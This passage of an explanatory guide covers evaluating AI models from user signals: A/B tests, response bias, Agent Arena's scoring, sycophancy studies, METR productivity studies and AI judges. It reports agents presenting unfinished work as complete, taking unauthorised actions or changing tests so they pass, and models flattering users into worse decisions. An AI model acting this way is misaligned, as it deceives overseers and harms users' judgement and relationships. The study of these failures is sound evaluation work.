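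Staff then choose one main measure before the test begins. If they look at twenty measures and report the best one, they will probably find a difference even if the assistants are identical. A sensible choice is the share of patrons who borrow or open something the assistant suggested within four weeks of first using it during the test. Staff should also track a few measures that mustn't get worse, such as waiting times and complaints at the desk.

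If this share is 30% with A and staff want an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 33%, they need about 3,800 patrons in each group. A library where 500 new people a month open the assistant would need over a year to fill both groups. It would do better to use live signals to find faults than to choose between the two.

The test should run long enough to include the number of patrons needed and cover whole weeks, since Saturday's patrons differ from Tuesday's. If patrons join over four weeks and each is followed for four weeks, the test lasts eight weeks.

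Before reading the result, staff should check the sizes of the groups. If 4,000 patrons reach A and only 3,600 reach B, an even random split would produce a gap that large less than once in 100,000 times. Perhaps B's page fails to load on old phones, and the patrons who own them are missing from B's results. Patrons who try B once and abandon it must also stay in B's group, because leaving them out would remove B's failures from the results.

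Suppose each group has 4,000 patrons, and 1,200 of A's and 1,320 of B's borrow or open a suggestion. B leads by 3 percentage points, with a margin of error of 2 points.

Some of that lead may be a *novelty effect*, in which people use something more because it is new. Staff can check by splitting the results by how long each patron has had the assistant. If B's lead is 4 points in patrons' first week, 2 in the second and 1 in the third and fourth, 1 point is the best forecast for an ordinary week. B can also be at a disadvantage, because regular patrons have learned how to phrase requests for A. People who have just joined the library are a useful comparison because both assistants are new to them.

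The two groups also borrow from the same shelves. If B is better at finding a popular book, its patrons will take the only copy and A's patrons will find it gone. The test then overstates what the library would gain by giving everyone B.

Random assignment can show that an assistant caused a difference in the main measure, but not that the measure reflects benefit. In 2025, for example, OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update because it flattered users, although it had done well in A/B tests.

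### What else could cause a signal

Explicit signals are opinions people give on purpose. Implicit signals are things people do while trying to get something done, and environmental signals come from the software and files an AI system works with. All of these signals have more than one possible cause.

| Signal | Kind | Usual reading | What else could cause it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thumbs up or down | Explicit | The answer was good or bad | Politeness, or annoyance that the book is on loan |
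| Survey after use | Explicit | Overall satisfaction | Only delighted or angry patrons replied |
| Rephrasing a request | Implicit | The answer missed the point | The request was vague, or the answer gave her a better idea |
| Copying text | Implicit | The text was useful | She is checking it elsewhere, or sending it to a friend as a joke |
| Downloading a file | Implicit | She wants to use it | She needs to inspect or repair it |
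| Returning | Implicit | Satisfaction | Habit, an unfinished task, or no alternative |
| Leaving without a reply | Implicit | She gave up | She got what she needed |
| An error message | Environmental | The AI made a mistake | A website was down |
| Tests passed | Environmental | The program works | The tests were too easy, or the AI changed them |

People may download files from Arena's Agent Mode, in which an AI agent carries out whole tasks for visitors, for very different reasons. Most presumably do so because the work is finished, but Arena also offers a special download link for rescuing files when a session has become unusable.

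An A/B test removes some of this ambiguity. Habits that patrons had before the test are about equally common in both groups, so they can't explain a difference in return visits. Unfinished tasks could still explain it, because the assistant affects how many there are. Suppose 1,400 of A's 4,000 patrons come back, and 1,600 of B's. Staff read a sample of the later conversations, with permission, and find that 10% of A's returning patrons and 30% of B's are repeating an old request. That leaves about 1,260 patrons who returned to A with something new and 1,120 who returned to B, so A has more of the returns the library wants.

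Environmental signals, such as whether a command runs, have the advantage that the agent's friendliness doesn't affect them. But many requests don't produce any such signal, and a program that runs without errors may do something the user never asked for.

### When pleased users press more often

Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings are the easiest signal to misread because so few people give them. Suppose 100,000 people use an assistant, 80,000 of them are satisfied, and everyone who rates it does so once and honestly.

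| | Satisfied users | Thumbs up | Thumbs down | Approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone presses at a rate of 1% | 80,000 | 800 | 200 | 80.0% |
| Satisfied users press at 1.25% | 80,000 | 1,000 | 200 | 83.3% |
| The same, but fewer users are satisfied | 78,000 | 975 | 220 | 81.6% |

In the second row, approval rises by 3.3 points although the assistant doesn't serve anyone better. This is *response bias*, a distortion that arises when the people who respond differ from those who don't. A small change could cause it, such as ending successful answers with "Glad that worked!" beside the button. In the third row, the new version satisfies 2,000 fewer people than the original but still gets a higher approval rate.

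An A/B test doesn't prevent this, because the assistant affects which users press the feedback button. A larger test would only make the false improvement look more certain.

Suppose 1% of 100,000 users press a feedback button, and 800 of them are satisfied and 200 aren't. True satisfaction could be anywhere from 0.8% to 99.8%, because the users who didn't press could all be dissatisfied or all be satisfied. These extremes are absurd, but the button data can't exclude them. If the developer instead asks 1,000 randomly chosen users and 600 reply, 480 of them satisfied, the possible range for those 1,000 people is 48% to 88%. That is still wide, but reminders that bring in more replies would narrow it.

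### Reading satisfaction from conversations

Developers can also look for signs of satisfaction in users' next messages. Nam, Salawa and Chandra (2025) tried this in *Reading Between the Lines*, using nine weeks of records from a coding assistant inside Google. The 372 software developers in their sample sent about 36,000 messages but gave a thumbs up or down to only about 200 of the assistant's replies, or 0.6%.

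The researchers had an AI model label the mood of each message that followed a reply. They had to separate the developers' own words from pasted error messages, which the model often mistook for anger. The model labelled about 7% of all messages negative and 1% positive, so it detected opinions more than 13 times as often as developers expressed them through the buttons.

Two of the researchers then labelled a sample by hand, and the model's labels matched theirs 75% of the time. The match was best for negative messages (85%) and worst for positive ones (69%). It was 75% for neutral messages, which matters because the model had called about three-quarters of all messages neutral. If a quarter of those labels were wrong, the model missed praise or annoyance in about 19% of all messages, more than twice the share it flagged.

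Developers' mood was also a weak predictor of whether they would return. The correlation between average mood in the first four weeks and any use of the assistant in the next four was 0.15, so mood accounted for about 2% of the variation in returning. Developers may have kept using a tool that irritated them because their work required it, or stopped using one they liked because a project ended.

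Conversations with a negative mood averaged about 10 messages, compared with 6 for positive and 4 for neutral ones. A company that treated long conversations as a sign of interest would therefore have counted some failures as successes. Part of the difference arises because longer conversations give users more chances to complain. Nam and colleagues recommend using mood mainly to find conversations worth reading, which seems right given the error rates.

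Other behaviour is at least as hard to interpret. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026) reports on mouse and eye movements as signs of what people think of an answer. These varied widely between people and depended strongly on the answer's length. Someone may spend a long time on an answer because it interests them or only because it is long.

Users' complaints can help improve a system even when they are a poor measure of its quality. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) tried to improve models using the content of complaints from two large collections of chats. This helped on short test questions but not on longer, more complex ones.

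Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, are more optimistic. They asked models to revise an answer, with or without seeing the user's complaint about it. On real conversations, seeing the complaint raised the share of problems fixed from 70% to 89% for a large model and from 26% to 53% for a small one. They attribute earlier disappointing results partly to AI judges, which often preferred a revision that hadn't fixed the problem.

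Their results on real conversations are less reliable, however, because an AI model judged whether each problem was fixed, and it agreed poorly with human checks (kappa 0.24). Agreement was much higher (0.81) in a second experiment, where the researchers planted the errors. Complaints helped there too, raising the large model's success rate from 86.3% to 95.6% and the small one's from 42.7% to 77.9%. But a model wrote those complaints, and real users are probably less clear about what is wrong.

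Even a clear complaint may apply to only one person. Don-Yehiya and colleagues give the example of a user who asks for a pasta recipe and later says it should be vegan. They had a model pick out the complaints that should change the answer for everyone who asks the same question, and only 47.9% qualified. If a developer trained a system on all the complaints, people who eat meat might start getting vegan recipes.

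### Agent Arena

On 4 June 2026, Arena launched Agent Arena, a ranking that combines all three kinds of signal. Visitors to Agent Mode bring their own tasks, and an agent works on them with tools such as web search and bash (a program that runs typed commands). Arena recorded 160,480 tasks in one week. Writing code was the largest category (17.5%), followed by research (10.8%) and planning (10.6%).

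Each session gets a randomly chosen model, and the visitor doesn't learn which one. This prevents people from saving their hardest tasks for the model they trust most. Unlike the library's test, this one assigns models by session, so one visitor may use many models over a month, and a later visit can't count for or against any of them.

Arena assigns models at random, but it may switch to another model partway through if a reply seems likely to fail and break the session. Such sessions should count against the model that started them, since otherwise an unreliable model's worst results would be left out of its score.

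At launch, the ranking used five signals:

| Signal at launch | How Arena scored it | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Confirmed success | The user's last press of "approve" or "disapprove" on a task | Explicit |
| Praise vs. complaint | Whether messages of praise outnumbered complaints | Read from the conversation |
| Steerability | Whether the user accepted the agent's fix after correcting it | Read from the conversation |
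| Bash recovery | How many further commands the agent needed after causing an error | Environmental |
| Tool hallucination | Whether the agent tried to use a tool that doesn't exist | Environmental |

For each signal, Arena estimates how much a model changes the result compared with a baseline in which every model is equally likely:

effect of a model = average result with that model − average result under the baseline

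Suppose three models complete 70%, 60% and 50% of their tasks. The baseline is their average, 60%, so their effects are +10, 0 and −10 points. If the first model got half of all sessions and the others a quarter each, the plain average over sessions would be 62.5%. The calculation restores the 60% baseline by giving less weight to sessions with over-represented models. This correction matters because, according to Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, the site usually gives models equal chances of selection but sometimes adjusts them. The calculation also gives recent sessions more weight.

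This kind of score depends on the other models in the comparison. If a fourth model is added and completes 80% of its tasks, the baseline rises to 65% and the first model's effect falls from +10 to +5, even though the first model works as well as before.

Arena later changed two of the signals because they rewarded the wrong thing. Under the original steerability score, an agent that made 20 mistakes and fixed 18 of them when corrected would have scored 90%. An agent that made two mistakes and fixed one would have scored 50%, even though it made far fewer mistakes and left fewer unfixed. Since 30 September, Arena has scored every reply it can judge, so getting something right the first time counts.

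Bash recovery had a similar fault, since an agent that never caused an error got no credit. The rules for spotting errors also sometimes flagged a search that had correctly found nothing. On 12 October, Arena renamed the signal bash reliability, began counting failures per command and started using an AI model to identify them. These changes moved many models in the ranking, although the models themselves had not changed.

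On 18 November 2026, Arena replaced the original ranking with the Agent Arena Index. The index has four signals: task completion (the new name for confirmed success), praise vs. complaint, steerability and bash reliability. Arena dropped tool hallucination. The Arena help page still describes bash reliability partly in terms of retries, so anyone using the scores should check which definition produced them.

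Task completion is still subject to response bias, because it depends on which visitors press the feedback buttons. Agent Mode asks for feedback at the end of a task, before the visitor continues, which probably gets more replies than an optional thumbs-up or thumbs-down. But some visitors may press "approve" just to move on.

### Averaging unlike signals

The index is the plain average of its four signals. Averaging them assumes that a point of praise is worth as much as a point of bash reliability, and that strength in one makes up for weakness in another. Consider two invented models, with effects in percentage points:

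| | Task completion | Praise vs. complaint | Steerability | Bash reliability | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | +2 | +1 | +1 | +12 | +4 |
| Model Y | +6 | +3 | +3 | 0 | +3 |

X wins, although Y does better on three of the four signals, including the one most users would care about. Bash reliability decides the result because the models differ most on it. An analyst could divide each effect by the typical spread of that signal across models. If the spreads are 3, 2, 2 and 12 points, Y leads by 1.25 to 0.67. But dividing by the spread isn't neutral either, since it treats a small difference as important whenever models score nearly the same on that signal.

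Weighting the four signals equally also doesn't give different qualities equal influence. A user who is happy with the result will often both approve the task and praise the agent, so two of the signals partly measure the same thing. Only 41% of sessions used bash in the week Arena described. The bash signal makes up a quarter of the index but is of little use to someone who wants an agent to plan a holiday.

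Arena's *Coding Index* (2026), which covers 69 models and 1,064,228 sessions, shows the effect. On 22 November, Claude Fable 5.2 (Max) led with 1,487 points, 107 ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 (Max). On task completion alone, Claude Sonnet 5.5 (Max) came first with 1,346, while Fable had 1,338 and Opus had 1,334. Fable's large overall lead must come mostly from the other signals. A typical task cost $33.11 with Fable and $8.60 with Opus, so a buyer who only wants the task finished might reasonably choose Opus.

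An average is convenient for a public ranking with many kinds of visitors, but the library has only one decision to make and can consider each signal separately. It could choose the assistant whose patrons more often get what they were looking for, as long as complaints and waiting times stay below limits it set beforehand.

Some failures won't appear in any signal that depends on the user noticing them. Arena found that agents sometimes left part of a job undone and presented it as complete. A user who believes the agent will probably press "approve" and may add praise. In October, Arena launched a separate Alignment Index, which uses the record of what the agent did to detect these false reports, actions the user hadn't authorised, and statements wrongly attributed to the user.

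## Checking whether people benefit from what they prefer

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began to release an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, and four days later it began to withdraw the update. Users who tried the new version before its release had liked it, but according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. This is *sycophancy*, an AI system's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user beyond what is warranted.

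### How a flattering model passed its tests

OpenAI trains its models on several rewards at once, such as rewards for answers that are correct, safe or liked by users. The April update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings people give in ChatGPT, and changed how the model used its memory of past conversations and recent information. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. This was the company's early assessment, not an experimental result, so people outside OpenAI can't tell how much of the sycophancy came from the ratings reward.

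Before the launch, the model did well on OpenAI's fixed sets of test prompts and in a small A/B test, which OpenAI judges by thumbs ratings, side-by-side choices and how much people use the model. No test in the release process measured sycophancy. A few expert testers, employees who spend time talking to each new model, said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI chose the favourable results over their impression and launched the update, which it later called the wrong decision. Because thumbs ratings were part of both the training and the A/B test, behaviour that the training had overdone was likely to score well in the test.

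The testers look right in hindsight, but OpenAI doesn't report how often testers had similar feelings about updates that turned out well. A company that held back every version somebody disliked would release very little. A vague objection is more useful if the tester attaches the conversation that caused it, because colleagues can then look for similar conversations.

OpenAI promised to treat personality and deception as possible reasons to block a launch, even if the evidence is only qualitative and the A/B test looks good. It also promised tests for sycophancy, a trial phase for volunteers and more weight for hands-on testing. In a shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would now "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". That should help with flattery that people get tired of, but it won't help when they stay satisfied,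 for example when a man is still pleased a year later that a chatbot took his side against his sister.

### Testing for sycophancy

Votes are a poor way to detect sycophancy, since the person voting is the one the system has flattered. The library can test for it directly by writing each of 100 requests in two versions. One is neutral: "Where can I find the town's newspapers from the 1920s?" The other includes a false belief: "I know the library threw out its newspapers from the 1920s, so which website has them?" The microfilm is still in the basement, so the right answer is the same for both. Suppose the library gets these results:

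| | Right answer, neutral version | Right answer, false belief | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 88 of 100 | 85 of 100 | 3 |
| B | 94 of 100 | 70 of 100 | 24 |

B knows more than A but gives in far more often. Staff who used only the neutral version would choose B, while staff who used only the other version might conclude that B was badly informed and ask the supplier to improve its knowledge rather than its tendency to give in.

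This test detects agreement with false statements but not *social sycophancy*, the term Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) use in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* for excessive approval of users' actions, views or self-image. For example, if someone writes "I think I did something wrong" and the system replies that they did what was right for them, it contradicts their statement but still flatters them.

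Cheng and colleagues tested 11 models on 11,587 prompts and used an AI judge to measure how often the replies endorsed what the user had done or planned to do. On 3,027 ordinary requests for advice, people endorsed the action 39% of the time, and the models' rate was 48% higher. Another 2,000 prompts came from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The community had judged the writer to be in the wrong in all of these posts, but the models sided with the writer in 51% of cases. On 6,560 statements about harmful actions, such as forging a supervisor's signature, the models endorsed the action 47% of the time.

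The paper's headline finding is that AI models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. This seems to be a difference in percentage points, because the three separate figures, 48, 51 and 47, average to about 49, and a relative increase can't be calculated for the forum posts, where the human rate was zero. If so, the models endorsed about 87% of the actions in the ordinary requests.

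The figure for harmful actions sounds worse than it is because the rates count only replies that clearly approved or disapproved. A typical model gave only 1,432 such replies to the 6,560 statements, so an endorsement rate of 47% means that it endorsed about 10% of all the statements. The models included GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3, so the rates may also be out of date. A buyer should run a similar test on the current versions.

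### What flattery does to a quarrel

High rates of endorsement don't show that anyone is worse off, so Cheng and colleagues tested for harm in three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In the first two, each participant imagined being someone whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong in one of four conflicts, and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised that person's actions. In the third, 800 participants recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it over eight turns with a model that either endorsed or criticised what they had done. The endorsing model sided with users about as often as leading commercial systems do.

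Participants then answered questions on scales from 1 to 7. The table gives the estimated effect of a sycophantic reply compared with a critical one, with 95% intervals:

| | Imagined conflict, tone varied (804 people) | Imagined conflict, stated source varied (801) | Real conflict, live chat (800) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling in the right | +2.07 (1.75 to 2.39) | +1.55 (1.21 to 1.88) | +1.03 (0.81 to 1.26) |
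| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 (−1.65 to −1.03) | −1.04 (−1.36 to −0.71) | −0.49 (−0.75 to −0.22) |
| Rated quality of the reply | +0.64 (0.30 to 0.97) | +0.90 (0.56 to 1.25) | +0.46 (0.27 to 0.66) |
| Likelihood of returning for advice | +0.83 (0.42 to 1.23) | +0.96 (0.55 to 1.38) | +0.61 (0.33 to 0.88) |

In the live chats, flattered participants were about 10% less willing to apologise, improve the situation or change their behaviour, and about 25% more convinced that they were right. When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75% of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received approval.

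A warm, human-like tone did not change these effects on people's judgement, so making an assistant sound more neutral probably wouldn't remove them. Labelling the reply as AI-written didn't help either. Participants rated replies lower when they believed an AI had written them, but the replies influenced them just as much. Many participants called the flattering model "objective" or "fair".

The main weakness is that the experiments had no neutral condition, so they can't show whether flattery made people less willing to apologise or criticism made them more willing. The researchers found that people often took "neutral" replies as approval. The missing condition matters less to someone choosing between a flattering assistant and a candid one, because the experiments measured the difference between the two. In the live chats, nobody could check who had been in the wrong, so some participants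 may have been right to feel surer of themselves. The imagined conflicts avoid that problem but are less realistic. Participants also reported only what they intended to do, straight after reading the reply.

Each participant also saw only one kind of reply, so the higher ratings don't come from comparing the two. Sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view. A judge who saw both replies side by side would come across that point of view, which might reduce the advantage of flattery. But a developer who ranked the two models by either users' ratings or their intention to return would choose the flattering one.

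### Ratings before and after regret

Cheng and colleagues' study ended before anyone had acted on the advice. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) found some evidence of what happens afterwards in conversations with Claude, the assistant made by Anthropic, where Sharma and McCain worked. The researchers used an AI model to check 1.5 million conversations for three risks: that users would come to believe false things, let the AI make moral judgements for them, or hand over decisions and actions that depend on their own values. They call this *disempowerment potential*. Severe cases were rare, and the most common kind, a risk of false beliefs, appeared in fewer than one in 1,000 conversations. All three risks were more frequent in conversations about relationships, lifestyle and health.

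The researchers then examined more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. Interactions with a moderate or severe risk of any of the three kinds had a higher share of thumbs up than average. The share was well below average when users had already acted against their values. Some had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude had written, then came back to say things like "it wasn't me" or "I should have listened to my own intuition".

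Part of that drop comes from how the cases were identified, because the AI model used expressions of regret as one of the signs. But users who had come to hold false beliefs, such as elaborate conspiracy theories, gave more thumbs up than average, even though some had ended relationships or lost money over those beliefs. Most had not noticed that anything was wrong. Asking people again later will therefore reveal some harms and miss others.

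The higher ratings don't prove that people liked the risky part of a conversation, because each rating covers the whole conversation. Nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful answer, and response bias may also affect the ratings. But Sharma and colleagues found the same pattern across topics, so it isn't just a result of people giving higher ratings when they talk about romantic relationships.

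A reward model doesn't necessarily copy the bias in users' ratings. The researchers wrote 360 prompts that invited disempowering answers, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 answer each one 32 times, and picked the best answers with a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless ones. This selection did not change the share of disempowering answers much, though the AI model that classified them was inconsistent, which could have hidden a small effect. A developer who wants a reward model to reduce disempowering answers would probably have to train for that specifically.

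### Feeling faster

People can also misjudge a benefit when nobody is flattering them. In early 2025, METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, tested this with 16 computer programmers (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). The programmers listed 246 real tasks from projects they had worked on for an average of five years, and a simulated coin toss decided whether they could use AI for each task.

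The programmers expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24%. After the study, they believed it had cut the time by 20%, but tasks actually took 19% longer with AI, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39%.

The programmers also reported those measured times themselves. People can record fairly well how long a task took them, and many of the programmers recorded their screens too. But to know how much time AI saved, they would need to know how long the same task would have taken without it, and nobody can observe that. A library patron has the same problem when a survey asks whether B saved her time.

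This slowdown result is now out of date. The programmers mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, and they knew their projects unusually well, which left less for an AI to add. A second experiment began in August 2025, but Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) call its results unreliable in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*. METR (2026) estimates that tasks took 18% less time with AI for ten of the original programmers and 4% less for 47 new ones, but both confidence intervals include zero. Between 30% and 50% of the programmers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk doing them without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. The experiment therefore missed many of the tasks where AI helps most, and METR thinks the real gain was probably larger.

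In May 2026, METR published a survey of 349 programmers, researchers and other technical workers. The median respondent said AI made them three times as fast, but the median increase in the value of their work was only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question. Speed can increase more than value because AI makes it easy to do things that were hardly worth doing before, such as building an interactive dashboard that a few people will look at once. Respondents also estimated that AI had already made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, when it was slowing down the programmers in the first experiment. The two groups had different people with different jobs, so both results could be right. But METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier experiment, reported the smallest gains of any group, which suggests that some of the other answers were too high.

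METR's latest experiment, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), compared two AI systems, so nobody had to work without AI. Participants were randomly assigned Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6, and all worked on making the same model-training script run faster. Those with Fable 5 got as far in about 4.4 hours as the others did in eight, making them about 1.8 times as fast. This was a pilot with a single task, but the design suits buyers, who usually want to know which of two systems helps more. Because everyone is given the same task, participants also can't hold back their favourite tasks.

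*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) also reports evidence of large gains at an AI company. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's research in autumn 2026 and estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, with a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how the benchmarks are analysed. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI.

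Even when people are right that AI makes them faster, their organisation as a whole may not benefit. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied records from 718 firms and found that AI increased programmers' coding productivity, but the firms' software output didn't rise to match. With AI agents, the cause was code review, where colleagues took longer to check the new code, commented more and sent more of it back. A survey of only the programmers who wrote the code would have missed this extra work.

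### What "good" should mean

Before measuring outcomes, evaluators must decide which ones count as good for people. Suppose a patron asks the library's assistant to help her write to her brother about who should look after their mother, and she gets two responses. Response A asks how her brother would describe the situation, drafts a mild letter and mentions a local service for carers. She picks response B, which says that he has treated her unfairly and drafts a sharper letter.

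Someone who believes in respecting people's **actual preferences** would count this as a win for B. It is her family, and she knows things about her brother that no evaluator does. Staff who discount her vote because they would have preferred A are replacing her taste with their own. She may even want somebody else to decide for her. Sharma and colleagues accept that the high ratings they found could reflect a real wish to defer, and they don't regard deference as harmful in itself. But she may have more than one actual preference, and respecting her choices doesn't settle which one to follow. On Monday she wants to send the letter, and by Friday her brother has stopped speaking to her and she wishes she hadn't sent it.

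One way to choose between them is to count her **informed preference**, which is what she would have picked on Monday if she had known how her brother would react. This corrects her mistakes without replacing her standards, so B still wins if she would send the same letter again. But *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* points out that people's preferences also change without their learning anything, by drifting or by adapting to an addictive or oppressive environment. If B tells the patron for a year that she is right, she may stop caring what her brother thinks. An evaluator who asked her then would record a satisfied user, even though her new preference is no better informed than her old one.

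A third view is that an assistant is good if it improves people's **welfare**, whatever they think of it. This makes most sense when people never discover the harm, like the Claude users who gave a thumbs up to conversations that had convinced them of a conspiracy. The usual objection is that this is paternalistic, because somebody has to decide what a good life is. A library would be abusing that power if it marked an assistant down for recommending romances instead of classics. Welfare can also be too narrow a standard, because it covers only the user. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, an apology might have helped the other person more than the participant who made it, so some of the harm they measured fell on people who never used the AI.

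*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* favours judging an AI system by norms that fit its role. It suggests that a general assistant should recognise that it may not know what the user wants. When a choice is hard, the assistant should help the user make an informed decision without pretending to know which option is best. It should also consider other people and respect the user's deeper values, which can matter more than an immediate request. Reference librarians already work to similar standards. They find sources and explain what these cover, but they don't take sides in family disputes.

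The paper's best argument is that developers' preference data already measure something like this, because a judge who says which answer follows the instructions better is assessing the answer as an example of its kind, not what would be best for the judge's own life. Norms can also protect people who don't vote. In the paper's example, most users might say they would enjoy a system that generates copyrighted stories, but that doesn't settle whether the system should generate them.

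One objection is that someone has to write the norms. The paper says everyone affected should negotiate them, but it doesn't claim to have a definitive list, and negotiations are slow. People with more influence could get their own preferences adopted as norms. Norms also change, and *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026) warns that a system trained on people's judgements keeps following the standards people had when the developer collected those judgements.

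For most library requests, these views lead to the same verdict. A patron who wants newspapers from the 1920s and finds them has what she prefers, would still prefer it with full information, is better off, and has received what a librarian should provide. The views lead to different verdicts mainly on personal advice, where flattery is also most tempting. The library could reasonably set a few norms that votes cannot override, such as never confirming a false statement to please a patron, and let patrons' informed preferences decide the rest. It generally shouldn't score patrons' welfare, but it should investigate if an assistant seems to be causing serious harm.

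### Following up the votes

To find out whether patrons benefit from the answers they choose, the library has to follow some of them after the vote.

Staff should choose the outcome before anyone sees an answer, as in an A/B test. Each patron writes down what she needs and by when, such as "local newspapers from the 1920s, by the end of the month". The outcome is whether she has it by then. A fixed goal is harder to inflate than a count of activity. If B suggests ten books for every request, loans may go up without patrons finding more of what they need. Counts of programmers' output have the same problem. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Starting from that figure, Kwa (2026) calculates that AI coding tools had more than doubled the effective output of the company's researchers. The calculation assumes that each line is as good and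 as concise as before, and some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree with the conclusion.

Patrons then compare the two answers and vote as usual. After the vote, the library randomly picks which answer each patron tries first, because if everyone followed the answer they voted for, nobody would find out how they would have done with the other. Patrons have to agree to this beforehand, and the library should leave out requests about health, debt or legal trouble, where following the worse answer could do serious harm.

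Suppose 400 new patrons take part, each with one request. As before, 220 vote for B and 180 for A. These are the numbers who get what they needed in time:

| | Tried A's answer first | Tried B's answer first |
|---|---|---|
| Voted for A | 66 of 90 (73%) | 54 of 90 (60%) |
| Voted for B | 77 of 110 (70%) | 66 of 110 (60%) |
| All | 143 of 200 (71.5%) | 120 of 200 (60%) |

B won the vote, but A's answers worked more often, by 11.5 percentage points with a margin of error of about 9. Individual patrons didn't benefit from following their own votes either. They succeeded in 132 of 200 cases (66%) when they tried the answer they had voted for, and in 131 of 200 (65.5%) when they tried the one they had rejected. If patrons could tell which answer would work for them, the first figure would be clearly higher.

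After the deadline, staff ask each patron to choose again. By then she knows where one answer led, and a librarian tells her where the other would have led. Suppose 88 of the 220 patrons who voted for B now choose A, and 36 of the 180 who voted for A now choose B. B's total falls to 220 − 88 + 36 = 168, or 42% of the 400 votes.

Some of those patrons would have changed their minds anyway. The library can estimate how many from the judges who repeated comparisons a week later without learning anything new. If 20% of those judges switched in each direction, inconsistency alone would have left B with 220 − 44 + 36 = 212 votes, or 53%. The remaining drop, from 53% to 42%, is only a rough estimate of the effect of knowing the consequences, partly because those judges were comparing answers to different requests.

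When staff should ask patrons about the result depends on the request. A patron knows by the day after the party whether a birthday poem went over well, but she may need months to find out whether a family history course was worth taking. Staff should ask what happened before they ask for an opinion, because someone who has spent an afternoon following B's advice may want to defend it. Patrons also tend to blame an assistant for bad luck, such as a wasted trip to get a book that another reader borrowed after B correctly said it was available. Staff should record whether each answer was right at the time, and report wasted trips caused by errors separately from those caused by luck.

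Some patrons won't reply, and those who gave up may be the least likely to. With permission, staff can use loan records and the sign-in sheet for the microfilm room to see what happened to them. But some patrons are misled and never notice, such as one who copied the wrong grandfather into her family tree. Neither the records nor a second vote will reveal these mistakes, so a librarian has to check a sample of the results, including those from patrons who say they are delighted.

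## Replacing some human judges with AI judges

The library's logs contain thousands of requests that no patron has judged. Collecting 4,000 more judgements would take another 400 volunteers making ten comparisons each. An AI judge could compare A's and B's answers to all those requests in an afternoon for very little money. Staff can still use the patrons' 400 votes to check how closely the AI judge follows patrons' preferences.

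### Two kinds of AI judge

The simpler kind of AI judge is a general language model with written instructions. Staff give it a request, both answers and the library's criteria, and ask which answer is better. They can use it without collecting votes first, and its output can include reasons for the choice. But its choices reflect its developer's training and may not match the preferences of the library's patrons.

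The other kind is a reward model, which a developer trains on people's votes. It usually scores one answer at a time, and training adjusts the scores until the answers people chose tend to have higher ones. The Bradley–Terry formula then turns the difference between two scores into a probability. If one answer scores 1.2 and the other 0.8, the model predicts that 60% of voters would pick the first. A reward model can learn preferences that voters couldn't have put into words, but it needs far more than the library's 400 votes.

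*Google warns LLM judges are biased & unreliable* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports Google's advice that general models used as judges can favour long answers, react to the order of the options and give too much weight to grammar or formatting. People like long answers too, but in *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual test of AI judges, most of the 12 judges favoured length even more than people did. People preferred the longer answer about 60% of the time. When people called a tie and an AI judge didn't, the judge picked the longer answer 69% of the time.

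### How much agreement is enough

Suppose staff run a general model on the 400 pairs that patrons have already judged, showing it each pair in both orders:

| | AI judge picks B | AI judge picks A | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patron picks B | 188 | 32 | 220 |
| Patron picks A | 68 | 112 | 180 |
| Total | 256 | 144 | 400 |

The AI judge agrees with the patron on 300 pairs, or 75%. That would be a poor result if two patrons usually agreed on 90% of pairs, but a good one if they agreed on 65%. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) quotes such a comparison from MT-bench, where two people agreed 81% to 82% of the time and GPT-4 agreed with people 80% to 85% of the time.

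An AI judge can agree with people more often than they agree with each other. If 80% of patrons prefer the same answer on each request, two random patrons agree only 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²), while an AI judge that always picks the majority's answer agrees with a random patron 80% of the time. Its agreement rate is higher because individual tastes don't affect its choices, but that doesn't make it a better judge of what any one patron needs.

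It also matters which assistant the disagreements favor. Disagreements between two patrons favor neither on average, because the patrons are interchangeable. But the AI judge picked B in 68 of its 100 disagreements with patrons, so it gives B a win rate of 64%, nine points higher than patrons did. A second AI judge might agree with the first on nearly everything and share the same bias. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) argues that consensus among AI judges is not the same as agreement with people.

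### Arena's AutoEval

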